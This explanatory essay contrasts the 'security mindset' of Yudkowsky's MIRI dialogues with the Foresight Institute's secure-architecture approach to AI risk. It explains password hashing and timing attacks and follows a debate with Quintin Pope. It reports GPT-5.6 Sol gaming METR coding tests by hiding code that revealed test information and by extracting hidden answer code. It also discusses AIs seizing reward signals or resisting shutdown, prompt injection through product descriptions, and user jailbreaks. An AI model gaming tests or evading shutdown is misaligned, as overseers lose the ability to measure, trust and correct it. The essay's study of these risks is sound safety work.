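# Security mindset and secure architecture: two meanings of computer security in AI safety

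## What AI safety took from computer security

Computer security is the study and practice of keeping computers working as their owners intend while somebody tries to make them do otherwise. People who write about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have borrowed from it in two ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took a habit of mind in which designers keep asking how their own design could fail and remove the assumptions its safety depends on. This habit is usually called the security mindset, a term Yudkowsky took from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute took a way of building software, conveniently called secure architecture, that restricts what each component can do so that even an untrusted program can cause only limited harm.

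The central texts date from 2017. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed an approach to dangerous technologies that was decentralised and based on computer security. The Foresight Institute presented the paper at a colloquium on catastrophic and existential risk at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 27–29 March. MIRI published two fictional dialogues by Yudkowsky, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* on 25 November and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* the next day. In both, a philanthropist and investor named Amber asks questions of Coral, a security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky.

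### The two institutions

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had come to think that getting such a system to share human values would be a separate problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to it. It took its present name in 2013 and worked for some years on mathematical questions about AI. By 2020 its leaders doubted that this work, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until somebody has solved the problem.

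Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 with Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology (the precise control of the structure of matter), and Duettmann is now its chief executive. The institute still funds work that reflects the outlook of the 2017 paper. Its grant programme, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, offers money, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, with a partner hub in Cape Town. One of the programme's stated aims is to counter the concentration of computing power, talent and decision-making in AI. Miller is a past grantee. A separate programme, *Secure AI*, includes a $10,000 prize for work that makes the secure way of using a computer also the easy way.

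The two circles have known each other from the start. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI* was "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering" in May 2000, two months before MIRI existed. When Peterson and colleagues set out their strategy in 2017, they named Yudkowsky among the people whose picture of the future they wanted to contrast with theirs.

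### Security and ordinary reliability

Near the start of the first dialogue, Amber questions whether security needs separate methods, since programmers already work hard to stop their systems from misbehaving. Coral answers with arithmetic. Suppose a system takes in one kilobyte at a time, so that there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰, and 10¹⁰⁰ of these make it do something its designer never intended. If inputs arrive with no connection to the flaw, the chance that any given one triggers it is 1 in 10²³⁰⁰. Even a system that received a billion inputs a second for the age of the universe would have received fewer than 10²⁷, so the chance of even one failure would be below 1 in 10²²⁷³. Random testing would almost certainly find no failures, but somebody who understands the system may be able to work out a bad input and send it on the first try.

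Yudkowsky made these numbers up, and real users don't send random strings of bits, but the example shows how the two goals differ. Reliability depends on how often failures occur in the conditions a system normally meets, while security depends on whether a failure exists that someone could find by looking for it, which no amount of normal use will settle. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says that companies routinely fix every bug that crashes their product in testing, ship it, and learn about the other holes after somebody else has found them. She doesn't call this a mistake if the product stays off the Internet, holds no money or valuable data, has too few users for one of them to turn hostile, and can't injure anybody.

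Amber concludes that security is hard because the programmer faces an opponent who may be cleverer. Coral thinks this is almost right, but that the search matters more than the opponent. Any process, hostile or not, exerts optimisation pressure when it searches for states with a certain result and so reaches rare states that chance would miss. A burglar trying windows does this, and so does a training procedure that tries out millions of small changes to a program and keeps whatever raises a score. If there is some strange way to get a high score without doing the job, the procedure may well find it, even though nothing in the process is hostile.

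AI safety has borrowed from computer security in two ways. Yudkowsky worries that the search inside an AI system could expose any false assumption in the system's design. Peterson and colleagues look mainly at what AI systems will do to the software around them. They expect advanced systems to find flaws in other programs and invent attacks on them, and they point out that any rule meant to restrain such systems is only as strong as the computers that enforce it.

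### The vocabulary of security

An *adversary* is anyone who deliberately tries to make a system do what its owner does not want. Adversaries differ greatly in skill, but the less skilled catch up over time. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, one of the most sophisticated malicious programs of its day, which less skilled attackers later learned to understand and reuse. They therefore plan for sophisticated attackers.

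A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an adversary can use. Coral and Amber discuss a classic one, the buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input, but the programmer forgets to make it check that the input fits. An adversary sends a string that is too long, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the return address, a number that determines which instruction the processor carries out next. Because the adversary chose the string, they also control that number and can make the processor jump to code that does what they want. Vulnerabilities occur at every level of a computer system, from the hardware to the people using it. In 2017 Peterson and colleagues judged the operating system, which manages the machine for all other programs, to be the easiest way in.

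The *attack surface* of a system is everything in it that an adversary can get at. Coral defines this broadly to include the parts that face the outside world, whatever those parts interact with, and whatever interacts with that. Every feature adds to the surface. She says this is why OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, does less than a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does. Its developers could not review that much more code with the same care.

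The *trusted computing base* consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. "Trusted" means only that the owner has to rely on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. A calculator program can crash without endangering anything else on the machine, but a fault in the core of the operating system can undo the protection of every program running on it. Designers therefore try to keep the trusted computing base small enough to check. It includes the hardware, and Peterson and colleagues worry about chips that leave the factory with a hidden trap door. They say that no existing proof of software security protects against such chips.

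*Confinement* means running a program so that it can affect the outside only through channels provided by whoever set it up. The Foresight paper gives an example in its discussion of weapons monitoring, where it favors a network of automatic monitors that watch for the making of dangerous weapons but reveal nothing to any human unless what they detect meets criteria that everyone agreed on beforehand. Such a monitor might process a great deal of private information, and confinement would leave it no way to pass that information on except through the agreed alarm.

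*Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that a program meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Such a proof can cover all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, while a test tries only some of them, so formal verification is one of the few direct answers to the kilobyte problem. However, the proof guarantees only what the specification states, and only if the assumptions hold. The best example Peterson and colleagues could offer is seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system core kept as small as possible). Its formal proof of security assumes, among other things, that the mathematical model of the hardware is accurate. Peterson and colleagues describe assumptions of this kind as counterfactual.

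### The vocabulary of AI risk

*Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Protecting the system against outsiders is not enough to achieve this. In the standard example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a powerful system with the goal of maximising the number of paperclips. It turns most of the matter in the solar system, including people, into paperclips. The system does this by following its instructions exactly, without anyone having broken into it.

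*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed meaning. Some people use it for a system that equals a human across all intellectual work. Peterson and colleagues use it for a system that exceeds human intelligence in all intellectual tasks, and they note that many people assume a human-level system would soon lead to one.

A *unitary takeover* is an event in which one AI system, or its owner, gains control over everyone else. Peterson and colleagues found the idea in Bostrom's work, where the first system to reach AGI quickly becomes dominant and then pursues whatever goal it has. Bostrom's response was to get that goal right. Peterson and colleagues reject this plan because they think even a successful version would end in a "Benevolent Dictator". They would rather spread many systems among many owners so that none can dominate.

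### Other things "security" means in AI

In current AI policy, "security" usually means something else again. One common use concerns the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which encode its capabilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, set out five levels of protection for weights, and later publications have turned levels into detailed standards. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, while *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the most capable state attackers. Another use concerns national security. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its press release, *Tackling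 AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. Some of the same engineering serves these purposes, but they concern who gets hold of an AI system and what people do with it. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still have built a system that does harm when the company itself runs it.

### The distinction in one example

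Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its supplies with company money. The security mindset means asking which assumptions about the agent could be false. It might misread invoices, follow instructions a seller has hidden in a product description, or take "cheapest" more literally than the finance director meant. The answers tend to lead to changes in the agent itself. Secure architecture means asking what the agent can reach if it goes wrong: which accounts it can draw on, how much it can spend before a human has to approve, and whether it can pass its permissions to another program. The company can then restrict that access without changing the agent.

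Neither of the 2017 texts uses these two names for the distinction, and both texts include questions of both kinds. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* contains a case very like the purchasing agent, a start-up whose drones buy and sell goods. Coral, who elsewhere talks mostly about assumptions, asks whether each day's drones carry only a limited part of the company's cash, and whether anyone checks paper receipts against the electronic records every evening. Peterson and colleagues devote about a page to doubts that the chip in a machine matches its designers' drawings. A company can and probably should ask both kinds of question about its agent, but a spending cap isn't evidence that the agent will buy the right things.

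## Security mindset: looking for false assumptions in one's own design

### Schneier's essay and "harmless failures"

Schneier described the security mindset in a short essay that *Wired* published on 20 March 2008 as *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*. He posted it on his own site five days later as *The Security Mindset*. In it, he recalls opening an ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address where the company would send them. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger gave it. His other example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it would be better to paint it on somebody else's valuables "and then call the police".

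Schneier says that good engineering involves thinking about how to make a thing work, while the security mindset involves thinking about how somebody could make it fail. He says this mindset doesn't come naturally to most people, including engineers, and is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. He was therefore curious about an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno encouraged students to post security reviews of everyday things. One student had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name, and she asked how a thief might use that. Schneier thought a reader could quibble with her analysis, but he cared that she had noticed the problem at all.

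Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a flood that changes the soil under a building, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. He added that natural failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones, so in practice it can be better to listen to the engineer.

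Later that month, the computer scientist Ed Felten replied on the blog Freedom to Tinker with *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. He pointed out that Schneier hadn't named any terrible consequence of misdirected ants, yet the possibility still bothers a security person. Felten calls this a harmless failure, meaning that an adversary can make something odd happen without directly hurting anybody. He thinks designers should eliminate such failures where they can, because a clever adversary can often combine several of them into something dangerous.

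His example was in the news at the time. Companies that didn't want replies to their bulk email often gave a made-up sender's address at donotreply.com. But the domain was real and belonged to Chet Faliszek, who according to Adam Shostack's blog had bought it in 2000 as a lark. He received people's replies as well as bounces, the automatic notices a mail server sends when it can't deliver a message, some of which included the original text. He ended up with bank account statements, information about military bases in Iraq, and a bank's network diagrams and vulnerability data.

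Felten reasons that the companies must have known they didn't own donotreply.com, and so must have thought any mail sent there was harmless. One reader found this too generous and suspected they had never considered that anybody would reply. The companies could have avoided the trouble by thinking hard about what mail might arrive there and realising that some of it was dangerous. They could also have decided that no good would come of using an address they didn't control, and fixed the problem without knowing what might go wrong. Felten prefers the second approach because it works even for people who aren't clever.

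### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill

MIRI's first dialogue quotes both Schneier and Felten, and Yudkowsky uses them to draw a distinction that he says is his own. The ants and the SmartWater illustrate what he calls ordinary paranoia, which is imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. The bounced emails illustrate a harder skill, which Coral describes as defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Amber suggests calling this "deep security". Coral isn't sure about the name, but she maintains that security professionals already mean both skills when they talk about a security mindset. She also maintains that people who have only the easier skill tend to overestimate how safe they are.

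Coral calls people who lack even ordinary paranoia happy innocents. Their typical invention is Fast XOR, a cipher that repeats a password alongside the data and combines the two bit by bit, writing a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they match. The output looks like noise, but combining it with the original data in the same way gives back the password. An attacker who can guess a short stretch of the original (many files of the same type begin the same way) therefore recovers some or all of the password and can start reading the rest. Coral imagines that if someone asked the inventor what could go wrong, he would answer that the cipher is so strong that anyone who loses the password will never see the data again.

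An ordinary paranoid who hears about donotreply.com estimates how likely it is that somebody will register the domain, decides that it isn't very likely, and goes back to more urgent problems. Coral notices instead that the design assumed those emails went nowhere, and that this was false. She then asks whether she can stop a bounced email from generating a reply or keep the original text out of the reply, whether the company should control the address itself, and whether anybody should be sending such things by unencrypted email at all. She asks these questions instead of trying to learn everything that can happen to a bounced email.

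This is also why a strange failure can matter more than its probability suggests. OpenBSD's developers treat any bug that might crash the system as a security hole. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, gives the example of a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the bug even though they expect no such alignment during the mission, because the crash shows that the code doesn't behave as they believed, and they don't know what else follows from that. The makers of a word processor might sensibly leave such a bug alone until a customer complained.

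### Search without an enemy

In Coral's one-kilobyte example, a system that received a billion random inputs a second would run for about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, on average, before receiving one that makes it misbehave, but someone who understands the code might write such an input in an afternoon.

A reader of Felten's post described a more realistic case. Some document formats mark the beginning and end of an attachment with the same random string of 32 bytes. A programmer may not bother to check whether the string also occurs inside the attachment, since the odds of a chance match are 1 in 2¹⁹² by the reader's figures. But if the program makes its "random" string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, someone who knows these may be able to predict the string and put it in a file on purpose. The odds might then be 1 in 100.

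Both cases involve an attacker, but for Yudkowsky the hard part is searching for false assumptions in one's own design. Coral denies that an attacker with an IQ of 160 must beat a designer with an IQ of 140, as if security were an arm-wrestling match. If a system has no bad states, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference.

Arbital puts the contrast between security and ordinary engineering in terms borrowed loosely from logic. A bridge builder needs to find one design *x* that stands up:

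∃*x*: *x* stands.

A security engineer has to find a design that withstands every attack *y* that an opponent could think of:

∃*x* ∀*y*: *x* withstands *y*.

A防 design that must withstand every possible attack is harder to get right and harder to verify, because surviving a hundred attacks doesn't prove that the next will fail. A similar problem arises when somebody gives an AI a score to maximise. Anyone who predicts that the AI will do *r* is claiming that *r* scores at least as well as every alternative, including those the designer hasn't thought of.

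Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, once suggested at a conference that an AI would do science and make art if its goal was to get better at compressing the data from its senses. Science does help, since a law of nature can summarise many observations. But an AI could do far better by building devices that encrypt an endless stream of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, after which it would compress to almost nothing. A similar problem affects AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises a numerical reward. Hutter pictured the agent's creators controlling the reward and using it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI, as defined, would seize the reward signal from them because doing so would earn a higher score. Neither example requires an AI that hates anyone. However, nobody can run AIXI, which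 would need unlimited computing power, and some readers of Yudkowsky's article doubted that the security analogy holds as far as he takes it.

### The password file

In MIRI's dialogue, the most detailed example of the deeper skill is password storage. A computer has to check its users' passwords, and the simplest way is to keep them all in a file. The system's security then depends on the assumption that nobody unauthorised can read that file.

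An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a special part of the disk. This still assumes that attackers can't read the file. It also assumes that the special code guarding the file has no bugs, although code that runs less often is more likely to have them, and that nobody can get data off the disk without going through that code.

Amber suggests encrypting the file. But if the computer can decrypt it to check a password, it must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker who can read the file may also be able to read the key. The system now depends on nobody getting both.

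Hiding seven keys in seven places adds less security than multiplying the odds would suggest. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of finding each key, and the chances were independent, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But the chances aren't independent, because an attacker who has found two keys has probably found a way to read straight from the disk and can get the other five the same way. Each hiding place also needs its own code, which may contain the bug that lets the attacker in. The system can still reconstruct every password, because it has to do so whenever somebody logs in, so the designer must still assume that nobody else can trigger that step.

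Making a design more complicated can make it less secure. According to Arbital, the designers of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, added a reflector wheel in 1926 that sent each letter back through the machine's three other wheels. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped the people breaking it.

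Coral's solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to calculate and, as far as anybody knows, infeasible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file can't log in with a stolen hash, because the computer would hash it again. The system no longer depends on nobody reading the file, but it does depend on nobody reversing the hash function and on nobody finding a password by hashing guesses until one matches. Coral accepts this in principle, because it is better to rely on two assumptions that are true than on one that is false.

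The assumption about guessing fails for common passwords. An attacker can hash a long list of them in advance and look up each stolen hash in that table. The usual remedy is a salt, a random string that the computer adds to the password before hashing and stores beside the hash. In Arbital's example, the password is "rainbow" and the salt is "Q4bL", so the computer hashes "Q4bLrainbow", which no ready-made table will contain. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody has such a table. But "rainbow" is still a bad password, because an attacker who has the file also has the salt and can try every password on the list against that one user.

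Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash function turns out to have a secret weakness. She approves of fallbacks as long as they don't make the system harder to understand, but she objects to relying on many weak defenses without a strong one. An amateur might apply twenty home-made codes in sequence, thinking that at least one of them must hold. She says an intern at the National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon.

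Arbital extends the story with a builder who keeps a single 20-character password, unhashed, on a machine in a fortress with twelve keys. He has mathematically proved that the program replies only "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to a wrong one. But the program compares the two passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess with the correct first character. An attacker can repeat the guesses until the difference shows, then move on to the next character. If the password uses the 95 characters on a standard keyboard, there are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possibilities, but the attacker has to distinguish only 95 candidates in each of 20 positions, or 1,900 in all. The proof was correct, but it covered only the program's replies and not how long they took. Real attackers used timing to find valid login names on old Unix servers,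 which ran their slow encryption step only when the name existed.

### The safety story

The password example is easy to follow once explained, but finding such solutions oneself is a deeper skill. Teachers have exercises for ordinary paranoia. One professor set a test that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students could pass only by finding a way to cheat. Coral can offer nothing as definite for the deeper skill. She advises ordinary paranoids to learn the standard solutions and ask a professional to check their reasoning, but in MIRI's second dialogue she worries that they would have trouble telling a competent professional from a fraud.

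She does offer one exercise, though she warns that it will probably not work. The designer first writes down the safety story, which is the chain of reasoning and factual assumptions behind the belief that a system is safe. The designer then asks whether the story includes every assumption it needs, and whether they really believe each one.

In MIRI's dialogue, Amber first states her assumption as the login system working to keep out attackers. Coral rejects this because it only says what Amber wants to happen. Amber then says that the password is too hard to guess, and later that it has enough entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Coral objects to both "too hard" and "enough." How much is enough depends on what the designer wants, so nobody can determine it just by inspecting the computer. A plain fact is useful in the exercise because someone can check it and find it false.

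Coral eventually supplies the facts herself. She believes that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) possibilities, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. If both are true, an attacker has at most about a 1 in 1,100 chance of guessing a given password. The trillion-guess limit depends on three other facts: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, no attacker keeps going for a month, and none opens as many as 300,000 connections at once. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so these conditions allow at most roughly 780 billion guesses, which is under a trillion.

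Writing the story this way makes its weak points easier to find. Somebody can test whether the one-second delay exists, and can look at the passwords people choose, which will probably show that the claim about 50 bits is false. A third problem, which Coral doesn't mention, is that an attacker who has stolen the file of hashes can make guesses on their own computers, where the one-second delay doesn't apply. At a billion guesses a second, a trillion take less than 17 minutes and all 2⁵⁰ take about 13 days. The story therefore still depends on nobody reading the file, which is the assumption that hashing was supposed to remove. A designer who had written only "the password is too hard to guess" could easily have missed this.

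Yudkowsky says he invented the exercise because he was trying to do something similar for AI, to get beyond "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone". His sample replacement concerns a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on its weights. The designer accepts that some settings of the weights would produce a network that works out how to kill the programmers, but claims that training will reach only settings with certain properties, and that no setting with those properties is murderous. Yudkowsky concedes that even this contains too much language about what the designer wants. He also doesn't specify the properties, and finding them is most of the problem.

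### Design rules for AI

In an aside from the dialogue, Yudkowsky describes a conversation about an AI that improves itself overnight. He had proposed measuring its progress so that it wouldn't do too much thinking without human involvement. The other person thought an AI was unlikely to gain power that fast. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess the speed. The system should measure its own improvement and, after a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked what happened, whether that improvement took a year or a millisecond. The design still assumes that the measurement and the suspension both work, and Yudkowsky allows that it might fail through some other mistake. He thinks that is a better problem than a system that hurts people while working as intended.

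He applies the same reasoning to permissions. An AI limited to a list of approved methods has to wait for permission to use a new one, so a slow or absent operator only delays it. If the AI instead has a list of forbidden methods, an operator has to be watching and say no in time when it discovers a method that isn't on the list.

His third rule is that an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something. A designer might be confident that an AI looking for a way onto the Internet won't find one, but this confidence depends on having thought of everything the AI might try. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which Yudkowsky and others last updated in April 2016, restates the rule as a test of whether the AI would cause a disaster if it suddenly knew everything and could do anything. If it would, only its present weakness keeps people safe, and the designers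 should treat that as a bug. They may still use estimates of what the AI can do to plan a second line of defence, such as a metal cage around the hardware to block radio signals.

### Avoiding a contest with the AI

Long before he wrote the dialogues, Yudkowsky argued that designers should not regard an AI as an enemy. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he complained that people worried about AI as they would about a human who might rebel or betray them, and so imagined piling safeguards on safeguards. He argued that those safeguards would matter only long after something had gone wrong, and that if an AI no longer wanted to be friendly, its makers had "already lost". In *What is Friendly AI?* he compared forcing friendliness on a resisting AI to charging at an open door, because the resistance was a human trait that people had read into the machine. He thought it just as mistaken to assume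 that, without any resistance, a designer could specify some goals and walk away.

In his 2001 book, Yudkowsky supported safeguards but asked the designer to be "a professional paranoid instead of an adversarial paranoid". He expected a friendly AI to see that radiation might flip a bit in its memory, or that a programming error might turn it into something it would now disapprove of, and to help build protections against this. The book's hopes for a "unity of will" between programmer and machine are far in tone from his later dialogues, where most ideas are presumed wrong until they have survived attack. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky criticised his younger self for continuing even after he had noticed the problem of friendliness. He thought he had mostly flinched from admitting that he wasn't ready to start coding.

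By the time of the Arbital articles, Yudkowsky had another reason to avoid a contest with an AI, which was that humans would lose. *AI safety mindset*, which he and others last edited in August 2017, adapts Schneier's distinction between cryptography that stops a little sister and cryptography that stops major governments. The article adds a third category, security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants, and judges this to be out of reach. Even an AI that could only exchange text with people might find ways to manipulate them. If somebody asks a security professional for an operating system that will stay unhackable for a century, with the fate of the world depending on it, the right answer is "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." The first line of defence should therefore be an AI that doesn't want to do harm. This applies the password lesson to security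 itself, because the design no longer assumes that humans can outwit the AI.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns this into a general rule that a design should never bring the AI and its operators into conflict. If an AI has an off-switch, designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. They would still be wise to keep an AI under development off the Internet, but as a precaution, just as engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor without expecting the core to melt down. If the AI did try to escape, its designers should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed.

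The rule is hard to follow even for a single button that suspends the AI. The AI would have to want the button to exist and to work, leave people free to decide whether to press it, and do nothing but stop when suspended. Each obvious way of adding these wishes seems to create a new problem. An AI that merely wants the button to exist will try to keep anyone from pressing it. If it wants people to press the button only when they wish to, it has a reason to influence their wishes. If it wants to shut down once somebody has pressed the button, it may first build a second AI to finish its work. Designers could try to make an AI that never thinks about the button, but an AI that is good at explaining the world will tend to discover it.

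These problems all arise from the AI's ordinary task. An AI that searches widely for ways to fetch coffee will, if it's smart enough, also search for ways to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it's off. Nobody has to program that second search, and Arbital calls preventing it a major open problem.

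## Whether AI design needs the security mindset

Most software companies do well enough by fixing bugs as they turn up. Yudkowsky's design rules ask for far more work, which is worth doing only if building an advanced AI is more like building a secure system than like building a word processor. Near the end of MIRI's second dialogue, Coral suggests that similar caution may be necessary wherever people want a complex system to stay robust while something searches hard through its possible states, above all when the search is creative enough to surprise them. Taken with the Arbital articles, her suggestion amounts to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

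1. Training an AI is a powerful search through possible programs, and a capable AI carries out another search whenever it plans.
2. Searches this strong reach states that the designers did not foresee.
3. Some of those states are disastrous.
4. A disaster of this kind may leave nobody able to try again.
5. Designers therefore can't rely on finding faults and fixing them, and need a system whose structure makes it safe.

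### Where the premises get their support

Having the security mindset doesn't show that any of these premises is true. On the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky also posted the dialogues, one reader claimed that anyone with the mindset would see most AIs as nuclear weapons. The reader compared making AIs do what people want to writing crash-proof software for a space probe, except that humanity could launch only one probe and whoever was quickest would launch it.

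Another reader, who also worried about AI, called this shallow and thought the danger followed from separate claims about AI. People can't write out a complex task in full, so an AI has to fill the gaps in what they ask for. Some harmful actions would help with almost any task. A precise description of what people want is very hard to write and fails under strong optimisation. An AI can also understand what people want without caring about it. This reader thought these claims justify the security mindset, so the mindset can't be used to justify them. Similarly, a security expert has no reason to fear that hackers will read a password in somebody's head without some reason to believe in mind-reading.

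This seems right, and the first reader largely conceded it. Removing every doubtful assumption from a design takes a lot of effort, and whether that effort is reasonable depends on how likely the premises are to be true.

### Systems that find unintended solutions

The claim that strong searches reach unforeseen states is the easiest to test. *IABIED Book Review*, a long review of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, describes a simple case from 2022. Researchers trained an AI on the video game CoinRun and rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they later put the coin in random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. "Go to the coin", "go to the end" and "go to something round" had all earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the training favoured the goal the researchers had in mind. They had assumed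 that a high score meant the AI was trying to get coins, and the search produced an AI that broke this assumption without any attacker being involved.

A much more capable system, GPT-5.6 Sol, provided a case in June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces Sol as the company's new flagship model. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, tested Sol to find its time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

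Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

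The result depended on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave an estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is nearly six years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

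This is good evidence that a capable AI looking for a high score will find routes that its testers didn't mean to leave open. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, since METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect the rate. Some of the cheating broke explicit rules, so the testers had foreseen the strategy and failed to prevent it, which is a different failure from not thinking of it. The damage was a spoiled measurement, and METR noticed the cheating and published what it found (after OpenAI had reviewed the text, though METR says this didn't alter its conclusions). These results don't show that an unforeseen state would be disastrous or impossible to recover from.

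### Pope's objection

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview, Quintin Pope denied that training an AI resembles security work. Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, argued that most fields aren't like computer security and that machine learning has too many odd results of its own for anyone to trust intuitions from other fields.

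Pope's main reason is that nobody is trying to defeat the person training the AI. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, it will keep doing so, because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) doesn't adapt to counter the method. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

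The contrast is sound, but whether 99% is close to a solution depends on what happens in the other 1% of cases. Suppose developers train 100 systems separately, and each has an independent 1% chance of turning out badly. The chance of at least one bad system is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Developers could tolerate that if they could recognise a bad system and retrain it, but not if one bad system were enough to cause an irreversible disaster.

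Pope accepts that AI systems face adversaries once the public can use them. ChatGPT kept to OpenAI's rules in most ordinary conversations but quickly broke them for a clever user. He points out that the user searched for inputs that would break the rules, and ChatGPT didn't steer conversations towards its own failure. He thinks this matters more than whether harmful inputs exist. Extreme pain or hunger could make anyone act badly, however moral, but people try to avoid being tortured into it. An AI that wanted to keep its values would likewise try to avoid inputs that break them, and Pope thinks it is far easier to give an AI that wish than to make it immune to every attack.

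GPT-5.6 Sol is an awkward case for this part of his argument because it found its way to the hidden source code while working on an ordinary task, without a hostile user leading it there.

One reader replied to Pope that training may produce an adversary even though the training itself isn't hostile. The reader thought most combinations of training data and scoring rule would produce a misaligned AI, so designers need the security mindset when they choose them. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and would make the mindset appropriate. But he thought researchers had already made enormous progress in stopping AIs from gaming their instructions, mostly by using large models that had learned from so much text that they generalised sensibly from a few examples. Three years later, METR recorded its highest rate of cheating in a flagship model, which suggests that using larger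 models hasn't eliminated this problem.

Pope also thought the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children, and imagined a parenting manual on how to prove that a child will have exactly the goals its parents intend. The same reader brought up childproofing, where parents look for whatever a toddler could reach. Childproofing protects the child's body and has little to do with values, as the reader more or less admitted. For values, the reader suggested a closer comparison with teaching methods that choose examples carefully so that pupils can't easily infer the wrong rule. The researchers who trained an AI on CoinRun could have used such a method.

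Part of this dispute is about what "security mindset" means. Pope took it to mean that intuitions from computer security are good at predicting which alignment research will be hard or useful. Schneier and Yudkowsky mean a habit of mind that someone can practise without believing that training is an enemy. Pope and Yudkowsky agree that designers should avoid creating a hostile intelligence, but they disagree about how hard that is.

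### Whether there would be a second try

Yudkowsky and Soares depend heavily on the claim that nobody would get a second try. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI vastly more intelligent than humans would almost certainly cause human extinction if built with anything like current methods. They explain why alignment is hard by comparing it to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, and they call the features that make such projects difficult "curses". The book's *Resources for Chapter 10* defines the task as reliably getting useful work out of such an AI without a catastrophe.

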